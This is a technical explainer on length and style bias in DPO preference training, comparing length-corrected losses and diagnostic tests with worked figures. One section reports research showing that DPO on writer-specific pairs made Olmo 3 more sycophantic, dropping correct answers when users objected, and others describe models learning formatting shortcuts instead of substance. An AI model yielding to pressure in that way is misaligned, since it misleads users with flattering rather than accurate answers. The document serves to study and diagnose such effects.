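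The table applies all these losses to two states of the example pair. In the first, the chosen response's log-probability has risen by 5 and the rejected one's has fallen by 10. In the second, the chosen response's has fallen by 5 and the rejected one's by 20. The calculation assumes that each change is spread evenly over the response's tokens.

| Loss | Settings | Margin: chosen up, rejected down | Margin: both down |
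|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta = 0.1$ | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| R-DPO | $\beta = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.01$ | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Length-normalised DPO | $\beta = 5$ | 1.11 | 1.39 |
| SimPO | $\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ | −0.56 | −0.44 |
| SamPO (average) | $\beta = 0.1$ | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| LD-DPO | $\beta = 0.1$, $\kappa = 0.5$ | 1.42 | 1.58 |

DPO and R-DPO score the two states equally. The other four losses give the second state a larger margin, even though the chosen response is less probable there than in the first. Because the rejected response is shorter here, a change in its log-probability affects the margin more than an equal change for the chosen response once the loss averages, samples or discounts tokens. Correcting for length in this way can therefore increase the reward for making a short rejected response less probable.

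### A comparison across six models

Liu and colleagues trained six models on UltraFeedback with each of these losses except length-normalised DPO. Three of the models had only been through SFT, and three were finished chat models. The table shows average results across the six models. MT-Bench scores are out of 10, and length is the average number of tokens per answer on AlpacaEval 2.

| Loss | Length-controlled win rate | Length | MT-Bench |
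|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 19.7% | 285 | 6.59 |
| DPO | 21.8% | 337 | 6.75 |
| R-DPO | 22.5% | 278 | 6.60 |
| SimPO | 21.7% | 316 | 6.66 |
| SamPO | 23.0% | 316 | 6.70 |
| LD-DPO | 25.4% | 270 | 6.90 |

R-DPO removed all the length that DPO added, but also lost almost all of DPO's gain on MT-Bench. SimPO and SamPO removed only about 40% of the added length. LD-DPO had the highest win rate on all six models and the shortest answers on average.

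The comparison favours LD-DPO, because Liu and colleagues tried ten values of its discount factor and reported the best for each model, while R-DPO and SimPO were each tested at one setting. R-DPO's penalty of 0.05 is also strong. At that value, a pair whose chosen response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a weight of less than 0.01. A milder penalty might have kept more of the gain on MT-Bench.

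Among the three chat models, the best discount factor ranged from 0.3 for Llama-2-13B-Chat to 0.6 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct. It was about 0.1 to 0.2 lower for the three models that had only been through SFT. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, lowering the factor from 1 to 0.5 produced most of the reduction in length, and scores fell when it went below 0.5. This suggests that the extra part of a longer response carries useful information about quality as well as length.

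### BA-DPO: learning the size of the bias

R-DPO requires the developer to choose the strength of the penalty. *BA-DPO* proposes learning it together with the model. The developer first declares a property that should not influence the labels. For length, a response counts as long if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other one. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BA-DPO}} = -\log\sigma(m + \theta\,\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \begin{cases}+1 & \text{if the chosen response is long}\\ -1 & \text{if the rejected response is long}\\ \;\;\,0 & \text{if neither is}\end{cases}$$

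and $\theta$ measures how strongly the annotators favour long responses. With $\theta = 0.8$, about the value learned on the human-labelled MultiPref dataset, a pair with a long chosen response starts with a weight of 0.31 and a pair with a long rejected response with 0.69. Other pairs keep a weight of 0.50. A second version learns a separate $\theta$ for each annotator, but it produced nearly the same models.

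The labels alone cannot determine $\theta$. If all annotators favour long responses by the same amount, their choices are the same as if long responses really were better by that amount. The *BA-DPO* paper proves this and concludes that the developer has to decide how much of the shared preference is legitimate. In its experiments, $\theta$ started at zero and came to account for most of the preference during training, so the model learned less of it.

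To check whether a trained model is still biased, the paper uses a held-out gap. It measures how often the implicit reward agrees with annotators' labels on new pairs, separately for pairs that differ in the declared property and pairs that do not:

$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{differ}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{same}}$$

Suppose a model agrees with the annotators on 72% of pairs in which one response is much longer and 60% of pairs with similar lengths, a gap of 0.12. A positive gap is a sign of length bias, because a model that has learned the annotators' preference for length can use it to predict their choices only in the first group. A negative gap suggests that the model favours the shorter response, which makes its predictions worse in the first group.

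A gap of zero may not be the right target. Responses that differ greatly in length may also differ more in quality, which would make the better one easier to identify. An unbiased model could then have a small positive gap.

The table shows the MultiPref results for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over three training runs.

| Loss | 0.5B: tokens | 0.5B: gap | 8B: tokens | 8B: gap |
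|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.126 | 378 | 0.095 |
| BA-DPO (one shared $\theta$) | 341 | 0.019 | 344 | 0.034 |
| R-DPO ($\alpha = 0.005$) | 311 | −0.040 | 317 | −0.038 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.088 | 383 | 0.061 |

BA-DPO removed about half of the added length and most of the gap. R-DPO removed more length but reversed the bias, giving a negative gap on both models. SamPO reduced the gap somewhat, but the smaller model's answers became longer than under standard DPO. On the larger model, the difference in length between SamPO and DPO was within the margin of error.

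R-DPO may have overshot because its correction grows with the length gap. In MultiPref, the longer response won about 73% of the pairs that differed in length by this definition. With $\alpha = 0.005$, R-DPO offsets a preference of that strength at a gap of 200 tokens and corrects more at larger gaps. If annotators respond mainly to which answer is longer rather than by how much, as the lawyers in the JudgmentBench experiment seemed to, R-DPO overcorrects for the largest gaps. BA-DPO instead applies the same correction to all pairs above its threshold.

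With $\alpha = 0.02$, the same point comes at a gap of only 50 tokens. At that setting, the smaller model's answers collapsed to 138 tokens. After adjusting for length, 70% of them used Markdown formatting, compared with 62% under DPO. The annotators also favoured Markdown, so suppressing length may have led the model to rely more on formatting.

### Why SamPO can lengthen or shorten answers

SamPO had the opposite effect in *Style-Debiased DPO*, where it shortened a model's answers to two words, so they no longer gave any reasons. The rejected response was longer in at least 98% of the dataset's pairs, and on average it was 2.2 to 3.5 times as long as the chosen one. The model trained with SamPO scored 57.3% on the multiple-choice test, compared with 56.0% for standard DPO at the same learning rate and 56.2% before preference training, but these differences are small relative to the variation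 between training runs.

The earlier toy model, in which training can change only the probability of stopping, suggests why equal token counts do not control length. Let $c$ be the change in the log-probability of carrying on after a token and $s$ the change in the log-probability of stopping. In standard DPO, both responses stop once, so $s$ cancels and the margin is $\beta G c$. SamPO always includes the ending of the shorter response but only sometimes samples the ending of the longer one. If the longer response has $L$ tokens, the average margin is

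$$\mathbb{E}[m_{\text{SamPO}}] = \beta\,\frac{G}{L}\,(c - s).$$

The model can widen the DPO margin by stopping less often when the chosen response is longer, or by stopping sooner when the rejected response is longer. Length-normalised DPO has a similar effect, because the ending makes up a larger share of a short response's average log-ratio. If the policy-to-reference log-ratio is $c$ each time the model continues and $s$ when it stops, the normalised margin from these choices is $\beta\,G\,(c-s)/(|y_w||y_l|)$, where $G = |y_w| - |y_l|$ and lengths include the end token.

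Suppose the chosen response has 90 tokens, the rejected one has 60, and the model's average length doubles from 80 to 160. The margin rises by about 0.019 under standard DPO, 0.023 under SamPO and 0.019 under length-normalised DPO with $\beta = 5$. If all these lengths were ten times as large, the increases under standard DPO and SamPO would stay the same, but the increase under length-normalised DPO would fall to 0.002. Length normalisation therefore limits this effect much more for long responses than for short ones.

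The toy model is only a partial explanation. LD-DPO also discounts the ending of the longer response, yet it shortened answers in Liu and colleagues' tests. The length of a real model's answers depends on their style and how much content they include, as well as on when the model stops.

### Style pairs that length alone could settle

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* divided each response's log-probability by its number of tokens because, with the standard loss, the model could have learned to tell chosen from rejected responses by length alone in most of the preference pairs. The study used 647 pairs to fine-tune Qwen3.5-4B for work with company filings. In 447 of them, the chosen response was a detailed analysis of about 190 to 226 words, and the rejected response was a version of about 86 to 100 words from which GPT-4o-mini had removed numbers, dates and section references. The other 200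 pairs were tool calls of equal length in which the rejected response named the wrong tool.

The style pairs were still easy after normalising, because the missing numbers and dates still identified the rejected responses. The loss kept falling as those responses became less probable. By the end of training, the average probability per token of the rejected text had fallen by a factor of about 1.2 million. Because the chosen responses stayed close to their original probability, this fall accounted for at least 96% of the margin.

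These figures come from the compressed 4-bit model used in training. With the same trained weights attached to the uncompressed model, the probability of the rejected text fell by a factor of several hundred. The size of the drop therefore depends heavily on how the model is stored, but training strongly suppressed the text in both cases.

The trained model extracted details from filings almost as well as before (97.0% against 97.5%), but its accuracy at sorting requests into five categories fell from 93.8% to 63.6%, partly because it invented new category names. The study trained no models with other losses, so the cause of this drop is unknown. Its results show, however, that a length-normalised loss can still push the probability of the rejected text to extremes when the pairs are easy to tell apart.

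Djuhera and colleagues normalised the loss, while *BA-DPO* and *Style-Debiased DPO* used the standard sum as their baseline. Developers call both versions DPO, so the name alone doesn't show which one a team used. For example, *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026), a report on a family of Japanese models, summarises the models' post-training simply as SFT and DPO. To compare results from different teams, a reader needs the formula and the value of $\beta$.

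### Choosing between the loss and the data

Changing the loss is usually cheaper than changing the pairs, but it depends on assumptions about the bias.

| Method | What the developer must decide or know | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Length cap | The largest acceptable gap | Lost pairs, especially for prompts that need long answers |
| Content-matched rewrites | Which changes preserve the content | Extra model calls and checks |
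| R-DPO | The strength of the length penalty | Trial runs, with a risk of overcorrection |
| Length-normalised DPO | A new value of $\beta$ | More influence for tokens in short responses |
| SimPO | $\beta$ and the target lead | No reference model to anchor training |
| SamPO | Nothing beyond the usual settings | Unused tokens and unpredictable effects on length |
| LD-DPO | The discount on excess tokens | Trial runs |
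| BA-DPO | Which property is a bias, and a threshold for it | One extra parameter, and no correction for undeclared biases |

None of the changes to the loss distinguishes long responses that won because they were better from those that won because they were longer. If the length gaps are equal, R-DPO gives the same low weight to a pair in which a complete proof beat an incomplete one and a pair in which a padded answer beat a concise one. Content-matched rewrites can separate these cases because they add comparisons in which only the length changes. A length cap can't separate them, but it limits the harm from a poorly chosen penalty. If no gap exceeds 100 tokens, R-DPO with $\alpha = 0.01$ keeps every pair's starting weight between 0.27 and 0.73.

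A developer can combine the two approaches, but should measure the length gap again after filtering and before setting a penalty. If the remaining pairs are already balanced, R-DPO's length term pushes the model towards short answers. BA-DPO can partly adjust, because the learned $\theta$ should be close to zero when long and short responses win equally often.

Ties conflict directly with a length penalty. For a tie with random labels, R-DPO's average loss is lowest when

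$$\hat r(y_{\text{long}}) - \hat r(y_{\text{short}}) = -\alpha\,\big(|y_{\text{long}}| - |y_{\text{short}}|\big),$$

so the model learns to favour the shorter of two equally good responses. The developer should therefore set $\alpha$ to zero for ties and apply the penalty only to ordinary pairs. The same applies to BA-DPO's $\theta$, since random labels contain no annotator bias to correct.

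## What length-matched pairs can still teach by accident

When the two responses in a pair are equally long, the part of the DPO margin that depends on the length gap is zero. Training can still widen the rest of the margin through any consistent difference between chosen and rejected text. That difference may be correctness, but it may also be formatting, tone, the opening words or the stylistic patterns of whichever model wrote the response. Length-controlled win rates do not correct for these features, so a developer who has matched lengths needs other checks for them.

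### Formatting and the writer's habits

Geng and colleagues' experiment with bold section headings is the clearest evidence that DPO can learn formatting from a small difference. The runs with swapped labels and with equal counts show that the difference in headings caused the change in the model's formatting. Fine-tuning the same model to imitate responses with nine headings raised the number of headings to only 24.6 per answer, compared with 81.1 after DPO with one extra heading.

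In ordinary data, formatting depends largely on the model that wrote the response. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied what happens when one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one. Suppose the chosen writer uses some feature in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the rejected writer in a share $p_r$. If the two write independently, a rule that picks the response with the feature, and guesses when both or neither have it, is right with probability

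$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,(p_c - p_r).$$

Suppose one model writes all the chosen responses and uses bold text in 70% of them, while another writes all the rejected responses and uses it in 30%. A rule that labels responses with bold text as chosen and the rest as rejected is then right 70% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not change this. If each model wrote the chosen response half the time, accuracy would fall to 50%.

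As with length gaps, an overall figure near 50% can hide opposite habits in different kinds of prompt.

To test the effect on training, Curci and colleagues took the prompts from an existing preference dataset for Olmo 2. Many models had written that dataset's responses, and a language-model judge had labelled them. The researchers generated new responses with five pairs of models and always marked the larger model's response as chosen. They then trained several models with length-normalised DPO. The table shows the average change in benchmark scores, in percentage points, for four of these models (from the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families) on seven benchmarks, and for Olmo 2 1B on four.

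| Writers (chosen / rejected) | Chosen response longer | Median gap (characters) | Four models | Olmo 2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many models, judge labels | 55.3% | +64 | +2.5 | +4.8 |
| Qwen3-4B / Qwen3-0.6B | 81.7% | +510 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B / Qwen3-0.6B | 81.5% | +524 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B / 9B | 87.0% | +723 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Olmo 2 7B / 1B | 47.7% | 0 | +0.5 | −0.9 |
| Olmo 2 32B / 1B | 43.8% | −8 | +1.0 | −0.4 |

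In the two Olmo 2 pairings, the chosen response was slightly less likely to be the longer one, yet training on them still brought much smaller gains than training on the original data, so length bias cannot explain the whole shortfall. Mistral-7B was the one exception, gaining about half a point from the original data and as much or more from two of the single pairings.

### What the separability test shows

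Curci and colleagues then tested whether formatting alone could identify the writer. They took responses to grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset and recorded eleven features of each, excluding length, such as bold text, numbered lists, boxed answers and the number of LaTeX symbols. They used logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features, to distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones on prompts not used in training.

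They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a random chosen response higher than a random rejected one, which is 50% by chance. The AUROC was 83% for an Olmo 2 pairing with little length bias and 100% for a second pairing, picked to show how extreme the problem can be.

The test shows that the mathematics data contains a shortcut, but not that DPO used it or that using it caused the poor benchmark results. A developer could often tell a good writer from a bad one by their formatting even if DPO learned only from their reasoning.

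Curci and colleagues acknowledge that they did not change the features directly, which they consider impractical in a large, varied dataset. Their other evidence is that the implicit reward ranked the pairs correctly about 27% more often with single-pair data, although benchmark scores improved less. They argue that the quality difference was the same in both settings, so the extra accuracy must come from the writers' habits. But the new responses came from different models and had different labels, so the quality difference may have changed too. A judge's labels are also noisier than a fixed rule's, which would lower accuracy on the original data.

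As an indirect test, they increased the number of writers to nine, ranked by benchmark scores instead of by a judge. The four models' average gain rose from 0.4 points with single pairings to 1.0. This fits their explanation, but the best single pairing also reached about 1.0, and the larger pool changed the quality of the responses as well as their variety.

A developer could test this more directly on a narrow dataset by removing the formatting from both responses in every mathematics pair, or giving both the same format, and training again. If the benchmark scores recovered, formatting would be at least part of the cause.

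### The case for contrasts between weak models

Geng and colleagues give good evidence that comparisons between two weak models' responses can be useful despite these habits. They removed every UltraFeedback response from a model roughly as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. DPO on the remaining pairs still raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average score on eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 59.0, while training it to imitate the chosen responses lowered the score to 54.0.

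In a second experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of the smaller Llama. The 8B model's average rose from 63.9 to 64.3. When they swapped the labels, it fell to 63.2, so the gain depended on which model's responses were preferred. But the swap reverses differences in both style and quality, so it cannot separate their effects.

Their large-scale result, that pairs from two small Qwen models matched the Tülu 3 data, is harder to reconcile with Curci and colleagues' findings. The studies differ in the prompts, the writers and the models trained. Both results are possible if a pair of models passes on a mixture of quality and habit, in proportions that vary from pair to pair.

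### Sycophancy from neutral pairs

A writer's habits can include behaviour that never appears in the preference data. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied sycophantic agreement, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly. They then challenged each answer in eleven ways, such as asking "Are you sure?" or claiming that an expert disagreed, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

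For Olmo 3 7B, the rate was 12.5% after supervised fine-tuning, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after the final stage of reinforcement learning. About half of the DPO pairs consist of a response from Qwen3-32B and one from Qwen3-0.6B. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 38.1% according to the paper's results table, or 35% according to its text. Training only on the pairs labelled by a GPT judge produced a rate of 21.1%.

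The explanation starts from what the labels mean when one model $C$ writes every chosen response and another model $R$ writes every rejected one. Given two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt, the probability that $C$ wrote the first and $R$ the second is

$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2) + p_C(y_2)\,p_R(y_1)} = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big), \qquad r(y) = \log\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}.$$

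This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model. The reward that best explains the labels is therefore the log-ratio of the two writers' probabilities, which measures how much more typical a response is of $C$ than of $R$. Putting this reward into the formula for the best model gives

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

A small $\beta$ exaggerates the differences between the writers. Suppose that the chosen writer opens 30% of its responses with a compliment, the rejected writer 20% and the reference model 25%, and that nothing else differs. The optimal model then opens 36% of its responses with a compliment when $\beta = 1$, and 99% when $\beta = 0.1$. Training normally stops well before this optimum, but the formula shows why a model can end up with a stronger habit than either writer. Qwen3-32B gave in to only 13.6% of challenges, far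 fewer than the model trained on its responses.

Blank and colleagues used this reasoning to predict how sycophantic a trained model would become. They regenerated the responses with nine models from three families and trained Olmo 3 on different pairings. They then compared its sycophancy with $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, the log-ratio of the sycophancy rates of the models that wrote the chosen and rejected responses. The table shows seven of the pairings.

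| Chosen writer | Rejected writer | Log-ratio | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 2.4 | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (44.9%) | Llama-3.2-1B (24.2%) | 0.6 | 22.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (26.3%) | Llama-3.2-1B (24.2%) | 0.1 | 21.9% |
| Olmo 2 32B (27.1%) | Olmo 2 7B (46.4%) | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (24.2%) | Llama-3.1-8B (44.9%) | −0.6 | 5.1% |
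| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | −3.1 | 0.6% |

The log-ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates ($R^2 = 0.76$, $p < 0.001$). The ratio mattered more than the chosen writer's own rate. Qwen3-4B is much less sycophantic than Llama-3.1-8B, but the model trained to prefer Qwen's responses became more sycophantic because the rejected writer almost never gave in.

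The correlation depends heavily on that rejected writer, Qwen3-0.6B. $R^2$ is only about 0.18 across the ten pairings without it in the paper's results table. Some drop is expected because the remaining log-ratios cover a much narrower range, but the evidence for a precise relationship is weaker than it appears from the headline figure.

The measured rates also depend on how the user objects. When the user suggested a specific wrong answer, Qwen3-0.6B, supposedly the less sycophantic model, gave in slightly more often than Qwen3-32B (59.1% versus 54.0%). Olmo 3 gave in about 97% of the time both before and after DPO. The study therefore shows a clear change in how Olmo 3 responds to general objections, but not to objections that suggest another answer.

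### Controls, and what a reader of the pairs would miss

The experiments with swapped writers show that the result depends on which model writes the chosen responses. When Qwen3-0.6B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3-32B wrote the rejected ones, the rate fell from 12.5% to 0.6%. The model trained on these pairs also did much worse on the full set of multiple-choice questions (39.3% correct, down from 56.3% before DPO), often because it failed to give a clear answer, so swapping the writers is not a useful remedy.

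A second control tested whether the transfer required a contrast between chosen and rejected responses. Fine-tuning Olmo 3 to imitate only the chosen responses raised sycophancy to 21.3%, less than half the increase from DPO. Six other preference losses raised it to between 32.4% and 44.5%. One of them was SimPO, which averages log-probabilities over tokens, so length normalisation does not prevent the transfer.

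Blank and colleagues also repeated the experiment with Tülu 3 8B. DPO on the original data, which had responses from a pool of models and labels from a GPT judge, lowered sycophancy from 11.4% to 7.0%. When they kept the prompts but replaced the responses with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate rose to 27.0%.

They then looked for sycophancy in the Olmo 3 pairs themselves. Only 4% of the pairs were conversations with several turns, and the user corrected the model on a matter of fact in just 11 of them. The model didn't abandon a correct answer in any of those 11.

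The chosen responses were not more agreeable in general either. A language-model judge that was not shown the labels classified 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones as agreeing with a view the user had expressed. When only one response in a pair accepted a false claim by the user, it was the chosen response 10.6% of the time. A reviewer who read these pairs one by one would conclude that they discouraged sycophancy.

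Two automatic methods also failed to find the source of the sycophancy. One compares the change in the model's internal activations during DPO with the difference between the chosen and rejected responses in each pair. Removing the 60,000 pairs that best matched the change hardly affected sycophancy, although the method had worked well for a different behaviour. The other picks pairs whose chosen responses become relatively more likely when the model is instructed to yield to social pressure. With Olmo's training settings, 25,000 such pairs produced no more sycophancy than 25,000 random ones.

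Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread thinly over the dataset. The failed searches are weak evidence for this on their own, since a better method might succeed. Sycophancy also rose steadily from 14.3% with 10,000 random Qwen pairs to 31.1% with 75,000, which more persuasively suggests that no small group of pairs is responsible.

Checks that look only at the text of each pair can therefore miss a habit that DPO will pass on. A developer can measure the habit in the models that write the responses before training, and in the trained model afterwards. Blank and colleagues recommend that the models writing the chosen and rejected responses have similar rates of sycophancy, or that a judge select from the responses of many models. They did not vary length, so the effect of a length cap on the transfer is unknown. A cap is unlikely to remove the signal, though, because the same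 two models still write the responses.

### The opening words

Two responses of equal length can still differ in their first sentence, for example if one begins with a direct answer and the other with an apology. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, truncated responses to test how much of the training signal comes from the early part.

In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained with DPO on the Skywork preference data, using only the first part of every response. The model's length-controlled win rate was 21.5% before training and 24.9% after training on whole responses. It was 25.2% after training on the first half of each response, 24.9% with the first 40% and 23.5% with the first third. With only the first quarter, the gain disappeared (21.1%).

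Reward models gave a similar result. On UltraFeedback, their average accuracy was 88% with whole responses, 87% with the first 40% of each response, and still 70.5% with the first tenth. The difference between a DPO-trained model's predictions and its reference model's was also largest for the first tokens it wrote, and shrank as the answer went on.

Qi and colleagues warn that preference training may therefore align only the start of a response. Their results are consistent with this, but an early signal need not be superficial. In their example, the user asks whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, and each response gives its answer in the first sentence. Later tokens also depend on earlier ones, so once an answer has begun as a list, both models will probably continue it, even if only the DPO-trained model would have started one.

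The cuts kept the same share of each response, so the longer response stayed longer and length remained a clue. At the 40% setting, for example, responses of 90 and 60 tokens became 36 and 24 tokens. Repeating the experiment on length-matched pairs would show more clearly how much the opening words matter.

A developer can check for a stock opening by counting the most common first phrases in the chosen and rejected responses. If "Certainly!" begins 40% of chosen responses and 5% of rejected ones, the simplest remedy is to delete it from both.

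### Artificial shortcuts at 10% and 90% strength

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) added spurious correlations to the data to measure how much they reduced accuracy. They compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which learns from individual responses marked good or bad rather than pairs). In some datasets, the chosen response contained an irrelevant word or date and the rejected one did not. In others, the correct answers came from an unusually narrow range.

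Each shortcut affected either 10% or 90% of the training examples. If the planted feature appeared nowhere else, a rule that used only this feature would pick the chosen response 55% of the time in the 10% case and 95% of the time in the 90% case. The tests used a wider range of questions than the training data. The table gives accuracy for five of the nine datasets, averaged over three Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

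| Task and shortcut | SFT, 10% → 90% | DPO, 10% → 90% | KTO, 10% → 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: certain words in chosen responses | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Mathematics: answers only from 1 to 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Questions on a document: a date in chosen responses | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Questions on a document: chosen response is "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
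| Writing under constraints: a three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

Making a shortcut more common often had little effect. Scores fell most when 90% of the chosen responses declined to answer, and the drop was largest for supervised fine-tuning because it taught the model to imitate those responses. DPO's scores changed by at most three points in every row. Shuieh and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every task. The preference methods did better in mathematics, while supervised fine-tuning usually did better on questions about a document.

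DPO's stability may partly reflect how little it trained the models. Shuieh and colleagues ran DPO for one pass at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, but ran supervised fine-tuning for three passes at a rate almost seven times as high. At the 10% strength, DPO's accuracy on the document questions was between 30.5% and 31.1% for all four datasets, as we would expect if training had barely changed the models. The results table does not include the models' accuracy before training, which would help to settle this.

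These experiments also measure accuracy, not how often the trained models used the planted feature. A model could add an irrelevant date to every answer and still be right. Testing the models on questions where the feature pointed to the wrong answer would show more directly whether they relied on it, but Shuieh and colleagues did not do this.

### Tests for substance and style

The most basic test a developer can run on the pairs before training is to see whether a classifier can predict which response is chosen from only the length and formatting of the two. The classifier should be trained and tested on separate prompts, and the developer should check its accuracy for each kind of prompt. High accuracy means that a model trained on the pairs could lower its loss without learning anything about content.

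Accuracy near 50% is reassuring but not conclusive, because the classifier can only use the features it is given. A weak habit can also matter over a long training run. In the earlier example, the chosen writer opened 30% of its responses with a compliment and the rejected writer 20%. A rule based on compliments would be right only 55% of the time, yet the best model at $\beta = 0.1$ would open almost every response with one.

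A longest-pairs baseline is useful when a developer selects part of a dataset using a quality measure. The developer trains one model on the selected pairs, another on the same number of pairs with the longest chosen responses, and a third on random pairs. If the first two models do equally well, the quality measure may only be selecting for long, detailed text. The baseline is still useful when pairs are length-matched, because both responses in a pair can be long.

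Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, show why it matters to compare a selected subset with a random one of the same size. On the Skywork data, training on the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins under an existing DPO model gave a length-controlled win rate of 20.6%, compared with 18.1% for the full dataset. But a random 10% gave 19.6%, so more than half of the improvement came from using fewer pairs. They report that a further experiment ruled out length as the only explanation for the rest.

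The trained model can also be tested on held-out pairs in which the better answer is shorter. A model that has learned to prefer substance should rank these about as accurately as equally difficult pairs in which the better answer is longer. Accuracy well below 50% on the first group means that the implicit reward tends to favour length over quality. This is a more direct version of the held-out gap used with BA-DPO, but it needs reliable labels, such as those from mathematics problems with known answers. A judge that favours long answers is not a suitable source.

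The same idea works for any feature if the developer can reverse its link with quality. If the chosen responses in training usually had bullet points, the reversed test set pairs a good answer in plain prose with a worse one in bullet points. The developer can then use the simple model that Yang and colleagues applied to the lawyers' judgements to divide the implicit reward's accuracy into a part for substance, $Q$, and a part for style, $S$. $Q$ is the average of the ordinary and reversed accuracies minus 50%, and $S$ is half the difference between them. The table applies this to three invented models.

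| Model | Accuracy, ordinary pairs | Accuracy, reversed pairs | Substance ($Q$) | Style ($S$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 30% | 5 points | 25 points |
| B | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 10 points |
| C | 70% | 70% | 20 points | 0 points |

On an ordinary test set, model A appears as good as model B and better than model C, although it has learned much less about substance. The calculation assumes that reversing the style doesn't change the quality difference, so the developer needs to check that the rewritten answers haven't lost or gained content.

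These tests measure how the implicit reward ranks existing text, which may not match what the model writes. To test its writing, a developer can ask for formats that the chosen responses did not use. Suppose those responses admitted uncertainty and also used bullet points. The developer can ask the trained model for a single sentence, a table or an email, and count how often it admits uncertainty. If it does so more often than the starting model in every format, it has probably learned the behaviour itself. If the improvement appears only in bulleted answers, the model has tied the behaviour to the format.

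The starting model needs to answer the same prompts, because admitting uncertainty may be harder in a short format. Blank and colleagues' study shows why changing the format is useful. Olmo 3's sycophancy appeared in short two-turn exchanges, which were rare in the training data, and a small change in the wording of the challenge raised the sycophancy rate from about 32% to 97%.

None of these tests identifies which feature of the data caused a problem. To find the cause, a developer has to change one feature and retrain, as Geng and colleagues did with headings.

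### When style is part of the answer

Style is sometimes part of what users want. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, and a user who asks for a table will not be satisfied with a paragraph. If the larger model in a pairing formats its answers better, that is one reason to prefer them, and a model trained to ignore formatting would be less useful.

In response to a version of this objection, Curci and colleagues argue that a format the task requires would appear in both responses, so a classifier could not use it to tell them apart. This holds only if both responses follow instructions equally well. If a prompt asks for the final answer after a special marker and the smaller model often omits it, the marker will be more common in chosen responses because they follow the instruction more often, which is a legitimate reason to prefer them.

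Their own results show that format can affect performance. IFEval, one of their seven benchmarks, tests whether a model follows instructions such as a required length or layout. It accounts for more than half of the average gain from the original judge-labelled data, and for nearly all of the gain from the pool of nine writers. Much of what models learned from the better datasets was therefore how to follow explicit instructions, including those about format.

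A developer cannot tell from the preference labels which stylistic preferences are legitimate, but can often tell from the prompt. One test is to ask the same question twice, requesting a list the first time and plain prose the second. A model that has learned to follow the user's wishes will change its format, while one that has learned a habit of using lists from its preference pairs will write a list both times.

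When a prompt does not specify a format, the developer needs evidence of which format users prefer for the same content. People can compare formatted and unformatted versions of one answer, with separate comparisons for recipes, casual questions and other kinds of request. The developer can keep a clear preference in the data, or use the pair as a tie if there is none.
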